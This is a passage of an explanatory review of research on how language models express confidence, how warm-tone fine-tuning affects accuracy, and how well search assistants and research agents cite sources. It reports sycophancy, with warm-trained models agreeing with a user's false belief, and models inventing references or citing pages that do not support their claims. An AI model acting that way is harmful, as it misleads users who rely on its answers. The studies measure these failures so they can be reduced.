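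In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined why the confidence reward falls short. They found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model outputs, so a model that rarely states 30% confidence has little chance to learn when 30% is appropriate. After training with the reward of Damani and colleagues, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

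To address this, they fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning on examples spread evenly across the range of confidence. Each example's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the score for that particular answer, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, a correct solution gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. The model learns reasoning only from correct solutions, but learns confidence from both correct and wrong ones. This cut the calibration error after reinforcement learning from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on other subjects.

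Wang and colleagues also trained models to say "low", "medium" or "high" instead of giving a percentage. The extra fine-tuning helped these models too, but their calibration error, 15.9% on mathematics and 20.3% elsewhere, was higher than with percentages, and the words separated right answers from wrong ones less well. A scholarly answer that uses only a few different hedges may lose information in the same way.

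### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling models how errors will be penalised, but this alone does not stop models from answering too often. An earlier attempt to train a model to follow a stated confidence threshold failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to a detail of the arithmetic.

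The usual training method compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the rewards are 1 and −1, and the adjusted scores are the same. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The rewards are then 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the spread is 5, so the adjusted scores are again 1 and −1. The adjustment cancels the harsher penalty, so the model has little reason to treat the two thresholds differently.

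He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training, which those rewards would otherwise have dominated. When they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a small Qwen model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model did respond to the instruction, but its accuracy was still below 90%.

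The method did far worse on SimpleQA's obscure facts, where even the larger of the two models missed the requested accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. The details of a scholarly reference, such as page numbers, are more like those facts than like mathematics problems, so stating an accuracy threshold would probably do little to stop a model from inventing them unless it could look them up.

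### Training models to sound warmer

The experiments so far set out to change how models express certainty. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether developers can change a model's tone without affecting its factual accuracy, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026).

In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts. Researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o itself. Newer models have since overtaken all five. When the warm and original versions answered the same questions in free text, the warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

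The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but none of the four task averages reaches 10, so that range must describe particular models or conditions.

When a question came with a personal remark expressing sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. (The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, said that sadness "nearly doubled" the gap, because it used a lower baseline of 6.8 points.) Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who is feeling down thinks the Earth is flat, and the original model corrects the mistake while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

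Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further checks:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training damaged the models generally | Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests | Little change, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on knowledge |
| Warm replies are shorter | Adjusting for length | A rise of 7.0 points remained |
| Any change of style would do this | Training three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies | From 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer |
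| Only training has this effect | Instructing three of the models to be warm | Similar but smaller and less consistent losses |

The cold versions were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. They made fewer errors than the warm versions throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. This is strong evidence that the tone of the training replies mattered. But the experiment had no version trained on the original replies, so we cannot tell how much harm training on these conversations would have done without any change of tone.

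### Whether tone or training data is to blame

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added the missing version, "adaptive" rewrites whose tone depended on the subject. They fine-tuned three small models on these, on warm rewrites and on the original replies, using 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. Three of their tests draw on the same question sets as the *Nature* study, covering misconceptions, trivia and medicine. The table gives the average fall in accuracy across those three tests, calculated from their results.

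| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 points | 6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 9.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Average | 6.3 points | 5.9 points |

Training on ordinary replies did about as much damage on average as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single factual questions. When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, even uniformly warm replies did little harm, and Llama's scores on misconceptions, trivia and medicine did not change at all. Some of those examples came from the training portions of the same question sets, so the models had already trained on similar questions, which makes the result less surprising.

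The study shows that fine-tuning can lower accuracy without any change of tone, but it does not show that warmth is harmless. Training on the warm replies harmed Llama and Qwen slightly more than training on the originals. The test of agreement with users' opinions could hardly have detected an effect, because the models already agreed with the user more than 90% of the time before training. The tests of misconceptions and medicine were multiple-choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found the damage in free-text answers and saw little change on standard tests. Shi and colleagues also did not use emotional remarks when testing the models trained on ordinary conversations.

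Their own results also include evidence that tone matters. One test measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. After training on the examples that resembled the tests, the uniformly warm version was less honest than the adaptive one in all three models, by 7 to 29 points. Both versions had learned from the same questions, so the difference must come from how the replies were written. The test has only 125 items, but the adaptive version also scored higher than the warm one in all three models after training on the ordinary conversations.

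It is unclear why the *Nature* study's cold models lost so little when the models trained on untouched replies lost so much. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may forget more easily. The one model that lost general knowledge in the *Nature* study was also its smallest. Rewriting may also have improved the replies in ways unrelated to tone, which would make the originals look worse by comparison. Unsuitable training data can probably lower accuracy overall, while a warm tone adds further errors, especially when the right answer means contradicting someone.

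### What this means for a scholarly tone

None of these experiments trained a model to write like a scholar. The cold replies come closest, and they suggest that a drier tone need not reduce accuracy. But they don't show that it improves accuracy, because cold training clearly reduced errors in only one of three models, Llama-70B. In the adaptive version, Shi and colleagues gave medical questions a professional tone. After training on the examples that resembled the tests, all three models scored 2 to 4 points lower on medical exam questions than their warm counterparts. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't support the idea that professional wording makes a model more reliable.

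"Direct and concise" is also a risky target for scholarly prose. A rewrite that removes sympathy may also remove "in this sample" and "may", and the model would then learn to omit them. Ibrahim and colleagues measured whether answers were right but did not report whether the cold models hedged less. They also left most refusals out of their error rates, so their results provide little evidence about whether a change of tone affects how often a model answers "I don't know."

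A developer who wants a scholarly chatbot would do better to train confidence directly, on questions with known answers, and to handle register separately. To isolate the effect of register, one could fine-tune the same model on three versions of the same research answers: the originals, a scholarly rewrite that keeps every qualification, and a scholarly rewrite that drops them. Comparing the first two would show the effect of register, and comparing the last two the effect of hedges. The tests should include free-text questions from users who are mistaken, because the warm models did worst on those.

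## Benchmark tests of retrieval and citation on research questions

Training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know where a paper appeared, but a scholar still needs the answer. Retrieval can often supply it by searching for passages that the model can then write from and cite.

Researchers measure how well chatbots retrieve and cite sources with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. In recent tests, systems that searched before answering rarely invented references. But many of their real references did not support the text, and the systems could not cite important papers their searches had missed.

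### How a retrieval system answers a question

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for answering scholarly questions in enough detail to follow each step. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington built the system, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026).

1. **Preparation.** The developers split 45 million open-access papers into passages of 250 words, about 234 million in all. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
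2. **Search.** The system turns the question into numbers too and fetches the 100 closest passages. It also looks up keywords in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and searches academic websites.
3. **Reranking.** A second program reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. This is more accurate than comparing numbers but slower, so it runs only on the passages already found. The system keeps at most three passages per paper, favours papers with many citations, and passes on the best ten.
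4. **Drafting.** A language model writes an answer that cites these passages.
5. **Self-criticism.** The model writes up to three comments on its draft, such as that it covers experiments on only one kind of task. If something is missing, the model also writes a new search query.
6. **Revision.** The system runs any new searches, and the model rewrites the answer to deal with each comment in turn.
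7. **Citation check.** The model looks for claims that need a source but lack one, and adds citations from the retrieved passages.

Any language model can do the writing. Asai and colleagues used GPT-4o and a much smaller open model, OpenScholar-8B, which they trained on about 130,000 examples, some of which the system had generated itself. The "8B" refers to the model's 8 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

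OpenScholar links every citation to a retrieved passage, so it doesn't cite papers that don't exist, but it can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't contain.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual measures of citation support. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and are fully supported by their cited passages taken together. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported sentence and either support it alone or are needed because the sentence's other citations would not be enough.

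Suppose a chatbot gives a five-sentence answer about napping, citing five invented sources, A to E.

| Sentence | What the cited passages contain | Fully supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who napped recalled more words than students who stayed awake. | A: this result | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Napping helped both students and retired people. | A: the result for students; B: the result for retired people | Yes | 2 of 2 |
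| Ninety-minute naps helped more than twenty-minute ones. | C: this comparison; D: how common napping is | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Napping prevents dementia. | E: in one survey, people who napped had dementia slightly less often | No | 0 of 1 |
| Most people would benefit from a daily nap. | No citation | No | None given |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations are useful, so citation precision is 4/6, or about 67%. Researchers often combine the two in a single score, called F1:

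F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Here that gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.67 / 1.27, or about 63%.

Some of these penalties are debatable. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that not every sentence needs a citation, and that precision may penalize extra citations too heavily. Excluding the last sentence from the count, because it is advice, would raise recall to 75%. Accepting source D as harmless background would raise precision to 83%.

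Neither measure shows whether an answer is true or complete. A system could copy the first passage it found, cite it, and score almost perfectly, so Gao and colleagues also scored correctness and fluency. Most benchmarks use a language model to check whether the cited sources support the answer. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) used human raters instead and reported a citation recall of 58.7% for Microsoft's Bing Chat.

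An early experiment by Gao and colleagues shows why a system should search before it writes. When ChatGPT wrote answers from five retrieved passages, citation recall was 73.6% and precision was 72.5%. When it answered from memory and a program then attached the closest matching passage to each sentence, both scores fell to 26.7%, although the answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts (38.3%, compared with 40.4%). The closest matching passage may not support the sentence it is attached to.

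### OpenScholar's results

Asai and colleagues built the ScholarQABench benchmark to test their system. It has 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, biomedicine, neuroscience and physics. Of these, 2,759 have no model answer, so they test only citations. The paper also mentions 208 long answers by experts. These appear to be 108 full answers, which took almost an hour each to write, and 100 lists of points that a good answer to a computer science question should include.

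Only those 100 computer science questions have a correctness score for answers that draw on several papers. The table shows both scores out of 100.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
| OpenScholar using GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 | $0.003 |
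| PaperQA2, another literature-review system | 45.6 | 48.0 | $0.30–2.30 |

OpenScholar-8B scored 6.1 points higher than GPT-4o on correctness and 5.5 points higher than PaperQA2. (The preprint's abstract gives 5% and 7%, which don't match its own results.)

"Correctness" here covers more than factual accuracy. Another model, GPT-4o Turbo, gave 60% of the marks for the experts' points and 40% for general qualities, including length, citations and quoted excerpts. GPT-4o therefore lost marks for poor citations as well as for omissions. With ordinary retrieval, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than OpenScholar-8B. PaperQA2 had nearly the same citation score as OpenScholar-8B but cost at least 100 times as much. It might have done better with the paywalled papers that Asai and colleagues could not give it.

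Reranking was the most important step for citations. Without it, citation F1 fell from 47.9 to 28.2 for OpenScholar-8B and from 39.5 to 22.9 for the GPT-4o version. Self-criticism helped only the larger model, GPT-4o, whose score fell to 31.0 without it, while OpenScholar-8B's rose slightly, to 50.2.

The most widely reported result is that GPT-4o often invented references when it had to answer from memory. In computer science, it cited an average of 5.7 papers per answer, of which 4.5 (79%) did not exist. In biomedicine, 5.0 of 5.2 (95%) did not exist. The paper's abstract gives the range as 78–90%. Asai and colleagues found no invented papers in OpenScholar-8B's answers, as expected from its design.

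Asai and colleagues also report that OpenScholar's citations are as accurate as those of human experts. On the 108 questions with full expert answers, OpenScholar-8B had a citation precision of 42.5% and a recall of 43.2%, compared with 44.4% and 41.5% for the experts. All of these scores are low, and researchers who had just copied out the supporting paragraphs are unlikely to have left more than half of their sentences unsupported. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too strict, because a citation in one sentence often covers the next. The comparison suggests that the system cites about as well as people do by this measure, but it can't show how often either is wrong.

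### Why experts preferred the system's answers

Sixteen researchers compared the systems' answers to the 108 questions with answers that other experts had written.

| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar using GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

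OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts', which could explain the preference. To test this, Asai and colleagues shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words, close to the experts' average. The judges still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full answers, so length alone can't explain the result. The difference in length may be larger in the *Nature* version. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives that version's averages as 1,447 and 706 words for the two systems and 424 for the experts.

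The judges' preferences reveal little about whether the cited papers support the answers. The judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little to read those papers. Asai and colleagues say the judges may have paid more attention to the overall writing than to accuracy. In a sample of 59 explanations, 29% mentioned how much an answer covered and only 9% mentioned citations. One judge preferred OpenScholar's answer about cooling tiny levitated particles because it had more detail, but complained that it cited theoretical papers for experimental techniques.

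### Whether GPT-4o was a fair comparison

These tests used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 by the time *Nature* published the work. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, calls GPT-4o "a deprecated model that no one uses anymore". He adds in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* (Turner, 2026) that newer models invent far fewer references in his experience, and that nobody has shown whether OpenScholar would still have an advantage over them.

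The objection is valid for the ranking. A small model's six-point lead over GPT-4o is no reason to choose that model over a current chatbot. The 78–90% figure is also out of date for chatbots in general, and it never applied to those that search the web.

The comparisons between versions of GPT-4o are more reliable because the underlying model stayed the same. Retrieved passages raised its citation F1 from 0.1 to 31.1, and OpenScholar's extra steps raised it to 39.5. Newer models may gain less from retrieval because they already know more, but without it they still don't know papers published after their training. OpenScholar-8B, a cheap model that anyone can download, cited about as well as a far more expensive system.

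Ai2 has since turned the computer science questions into a new benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2. Asai and colleagues do not claim that such systems can fully automate literature reviews, and Nature Asia (2026) repeats this caution in its press release.

### HalluHard: checking citations against full texts

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a harder benchmark, *HALLUHARD*. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. They based the research questions on papers published up to 2023, half of them obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half well known (more than 1,000).

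A language model plays the user. It reads each answer and asks two follow-up questions, which makes three turns per conversation. Outside programming, every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. A second language model then checks a sample of the claims:

1. It picks out claims that come with a reference.
2. It searches the web for the cited work, in up to five rounds, and opens full texts, including PDFs.
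3. It selects the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference is real and correct, and whether the source supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model claimed that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cited the right paper with a correct reference, but the paper contradicts the claim, because SimpleQA's designers deliberately chose questions whose answers don't change over time.

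The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% across the four domains, compared with 60.0% without web search. Web search lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. The tests covered the models themselves, not the research agents that companies offer to the public.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the reference failed and how often any part of the check failed. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not support them.

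| Model | Invented or incorrect reference | Correct reference that doesn't support the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Web search removed about four-fifths of the bad references in both models. It also halved the share of Claude's claims that had a correct reference that did not support them, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2. With search, nearly all of GPT-5.2's references were real, which might have led readers to trust its answers much more, although almost half of its claims still lacked support from the works it cited.

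Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they may have cited papers after seeing only a short extract. Claude also cited more encyclopaedic pages and fewer research papers than GPT-5.2, so its lower rate may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, though a scholar would often prefer the research paper.

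### What counts as an error in HalluHard

HalluHard's rates are high partly because its rules are strict. Under the published instructions for legal questions, which resemble those for research questions, the judge must reject a reference if any detail is wrong, such as the year, and a claim if the source supports only part of it. A claim can therefore count as a hallucination even if most of it is true. This standard is reasonable for scholarly readers, but some may take "hallucination" to mean that the model made everything up.

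The test is lenient in other ways. It ignores claims without a reference, which citation recall would count as failures. Under the legal instructions, the program that collects claims should also skip hedging and expressions of uncertainty. The results therefore don't measure whether a model's hedges were appropriate, and a model might lower its rate by hedging its least certain claims.

The judge also makes mistakes, as a check of more than 120 claims from ten answers by two postgraduate students showed. The judge agreed with the students on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those support decisions. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain why there are so many more unsupported claims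 than bad references.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, whose rates are probably lower because newer models in the test generally did better than older ones. On research questions, for example, the rate without web search or extended reasoning fell from 91.1% for GPT-5 to 79.4% for GPT-5.2.

### How errors grow during a conversation

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes because each answer's input includes the whole conversation. On research questions, the share of incorrect first-turn references that reappeared later ranged from 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 (10 of 256) to 20% for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning (34 of 166).

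Repetition is probably only part of the explanation, since most bad references did not come back. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for more specific details, which are harder to get right. Error rates fell in programming, where later questions narrowed the task to fixing a particular function. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking the same follow-up question in a new conversation. Until someone does, starting a new conversation for an important question is an easy precaution.

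A smaller experiment links these errors to the theory that models guess when a guess might earn credit. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure papers and artworks, and about invented ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented works but tended to give false details about the real ones. One possible reason is that a model has seen enough about an obscure paper to make a guess worthwhile but not enough to make it reliable. On this evidence, a chatbot's refusal to describe a fake paper doesn't show that it will be careful with an obscure real one.

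### How much of each source the model sees

If models misreport papers because they are given only extracts, giving them more of each paper should help. In July 2026, Chaganti tested this in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* with a 4-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop.

Chaganti took 63 machine-learning papers from 2025 and turned each title and abstract into a research question. The model wrote a cited report on each question, using a collection of 1,062 documents that included the papers' own references. It worked either from search results from the collection or from papers supplied from the original paper's reference list. Chaganti also varied how many characters of each source the model saw, from 400 (roughly 60 words) to 1,500.

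Chaganti's "faithfulness" is the share of cited claims that their sources support, whereas MetaFaith measured how well wording matches confidence. Chaganti's "coverage" is faithfulness multiplied by the proportion of the original references that the report cites.

| Characters per source | Faithfulness, searched sources | Faithfulness, supplied sources | Coverage, searched sources | Coverage, supplied sources |
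|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 800 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1,200 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Showing the model more of each source raised faithfulness from 0.45 to 0.58 when it relied on search. Most of the gain came from lengthening the extracts from 400 to 800 characters. Since the extracts always began at the top of the document, with the title and abstract, the model may have benefited mainly from seeing more of the abstract. The experiment does not measure how much the model would gain from seeing a paper's methods or results.

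Coverage hardly improved because the search found only 43% of the original references, and more careful reading could not recover the others. The model cited about 92% of the references found, or about 40% of the full list. However, original reference lists are an imperfect standard, since another paper might support a claim just as well.

Deleting or rewriting weak claims after drafting did not solve this problem either. In a separate test with shorter reports, three such methods raised faithfulness from 0.44 to 0.66–0.69. But they reduced the share of original references cited from 39% to 27–30%, so coverage rose only from 0.17 to 0.18–0.20.

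Longer extracts also raised faithfulness when scored by a second automatic judge, from 0.44 to 0.61 for searched sources. But the two judges disagreed on a quarter of the claims, and no person checked them. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the exact scores or the verdict on any one claim.

Even at its best, the model cited no source for more than half of its sentences, and about 42% of its cited claims lacked support. If each cited sentence makes one claim, only about 27% of all sentences had a supporting source.

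When Asai and colleagues gave the standard Llama 3.1 8B model more than ten passages, its correctness and citation scores both fell, while their specially trained version handled twenty. A small model may therefore do better with a few long extracts than with many short ones, although neither study compared the two directly. Models may also fail to use relevant papers they are given. Even when Chaganti supplied papers from the original reference lists, the reports cited only about 60% of the works on those lists.

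## Audits of search assistants and research agents in public use

In benchmark tests, researchers often choose the collection of papers, the search method or both, but most people use finished products, such as the search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Many of these products include a *research agent*, which searches many sources over several steps and writes a long cited report. Outsiders can't see how a product picks its sources, but they can open the links and compare each page with the sentence that cites it.

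Auditors who have checked citations since 2025 mostly found working links to relevant pages, but the pages often did not support the sentences that cited them. The failure rate for leading systems ranged from about one citation in eight to more than two in three, depending on the system and how the auditors counted.

### Two tables for every answer

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search assistants and research agents on 303 questions. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135. The other 168 were debate questions that lean to one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The auditors collected the answers from the products' websites because the versions for software developers leave out some of what a user sees.

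A language model first splits each answer into statements. The auditors then build two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the product lists. One table records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it, according to a language model given the sources' full text.

In an invented example, a user asks why cities should ban cars from their centres. The product opens with "Great question!", makes four statements and lists sources A, B and C.

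| Statement | Sources cited (first table) | Sources that support it (second table) |
|---|---|---|
| Car-free centres have cleaner air. | A | A, C |
| Shops there earn more. | B | C |
| Residents walk more. | A, B | A |
| Buses run faster. | B | None |

The two tables and the wording of the answer give eight measures:

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help to answer the question | 4 of 5 |
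| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that the answer never cites | 1 of 3 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 4 |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to cover every supported statement | 2 of 3 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 2 of 5 |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of all supporting links between sources and statements that the answer cites | 2 of 4 |
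| One-sided answer | Whether a debate answer lacks points for one of the sides | Yes |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided answer also has the highest of five levels of confidence | Depends on the wording |

The claim about shops shows why the auditors need both tables. Source C supports it, but the answer cites B, so a reader who follows the link finds no support for the claim. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues often saw this mistake in the real products.

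Citation accuracy is close to the citation precision used in benchmarks. Citation thoroughness is stricter than journal standards, since scholars rarely cite every source that supports a claim. None of the eight measures tests whether an answer is true.

### Less confident but still one-sided

These are the results for five research modes and GPT-5's ordinary search mode in August 2025. The companies have since updated their products.

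| Product | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com, research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity, research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini, research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% | 16.4% |

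The paper's abstract gives citation accuracy as 40–80%, but GPT-5's ordinary search falls below that range, and the discussion gives Gemini's figure as 40.3% instead of 50.3%. GPT-5's research reports, which had the best result, averaged 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, so about 41 of the roughly 200 citations in a typical report would have been wrong.

The very high rates of unsupported statements are harder to believe. Perplexity's research reports averaged about six citations, of which three or four should have been accurate. They also averaged about seven relevant statements, and if 97.5% of those had no support, the reports could have contained almost no accurate citations. Copilot's figures have the same problem. The citation accuracy figures are more plausible, but both columns should be treated with caution because they are inconsistent with each other.

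Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that research modes were less overconfident than ordinary search, most clearly for Perplexity. Its ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of debate questions and sounded very confident in more than 90%, so at least 73% of its answers were both one-sided and very confident. In its research mode, only 5.6% were both. GPT-5's share hardly changed, from 16.4% in ordinary search to 15.2% in research mode.

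More cautious wording did not make the answers more balanced. Copilot's research mode was never overconfident, yet 95% of its answers gave only one side. GPT-5's research mode argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why there should be one, and against a ban when asked why there should not. Someone who asks for the case for a ban may want only that, so a one-sided answer is not always a fault. But an answer needed only one opposing point to avoid being counted as one-sided, and a literature review that left out all contrary evidence would mislead its readers even if every citation were accurate.

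### Links that open, pages on topic, claims supported

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked separately whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. They ran 14 models on 130 research questions using their own research agent, so the results describe the models and not the companies' research products. The table shows seven of the models.

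| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links of the commercial models, but the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims. A reader who only opened the links and glanced at the headlines would therefore catch few of its errors.

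The figures in the last column are probably too low because the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Writers often do use a citation this way, but sometimes they mean it to cover only the last sentence. The program then counts the source as failing to support claims that the writer never attributed to it.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use a tool, for example to search the web, before finishing a report.

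| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Across all these settings, at least 92% of links opened and at least 92% of pages were on topic. The paper reports that support fell by "approximately 42%" on average, which is the mean of a 62-percentage-point drop for one model and a 22-point drop for the other. GPT-5.4 lost most of its accuracy in the first step, from 2 to 10 tool uses, and in the last, from 100 to 150. Claude's accuracy declined gradually and nearly stopped falling after 50 tool uses.

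Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. That is plausible, but a model that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. A study could separate these explanations by keeping the list of claims fixed and varying only the number of sources. Chaganti's finding that longer extracts improved support doesn't contradict the result, because longer extracts give the model more of each source without adding sources to combine.

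### Real sources that still mislead

A page can support a claim and still be a poor source for it, as when a supplement seller's blog backs up a statement about vitamins. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether cited pages were good sources as well as whether they supported the claims. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance. They put each question to ten models with web search, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, and assessed 761,495 citations in the answers.

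| Type of failure | Example | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| The page's purpose conflicts with the question | An advertisement cited for a factual question | 5.1% |
| The source is the wrong type for the subject | A personal blog cited for a medical question | 27.1% |
| The answer distorts the source | A claim that does not appear on the page | 30.6% |

The first two types depend on fixed scoring grids. A model sorts each page into a category, such as official institution, research or blog, and the grid gives that category a score for each subject. Panels of ten specialists per subject checked the scores and agreed closely with them. Because the grid scores categories and not individual pages, it makes no allowance for an eminent doctor's careful blog or a poor research paper.

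The three failures occurred almost independently. If they were independent, 0.42% of citations (0.051 × 0.271 × 0.306) should fail in all three ways, and 0.42% did. A further 19.8% failed only because the source was the wrong type, so an audit that checked only whether the source supported the claim would have passed them.

Models that represented their sources accurately tended to choose worse ones. GPT-5 distorted 42.3% of its sources but chose the wrong type 8.0% of the time, while a Claude Haiku model distorted 12.3% and chose the wrong type 30.1% of the time. Fan and colleagues had noticed a similar contrast between Claude and GPT-5.2 on research questions. Both kinds of error matter for scholarly use. Across all ten models in the newer audit, 8.8% of citations led to research and 17.5% to official institutions, compared with 29.2% to blogs and social media and 21.1% to companies. The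 share of research might be higher for questions from academics.

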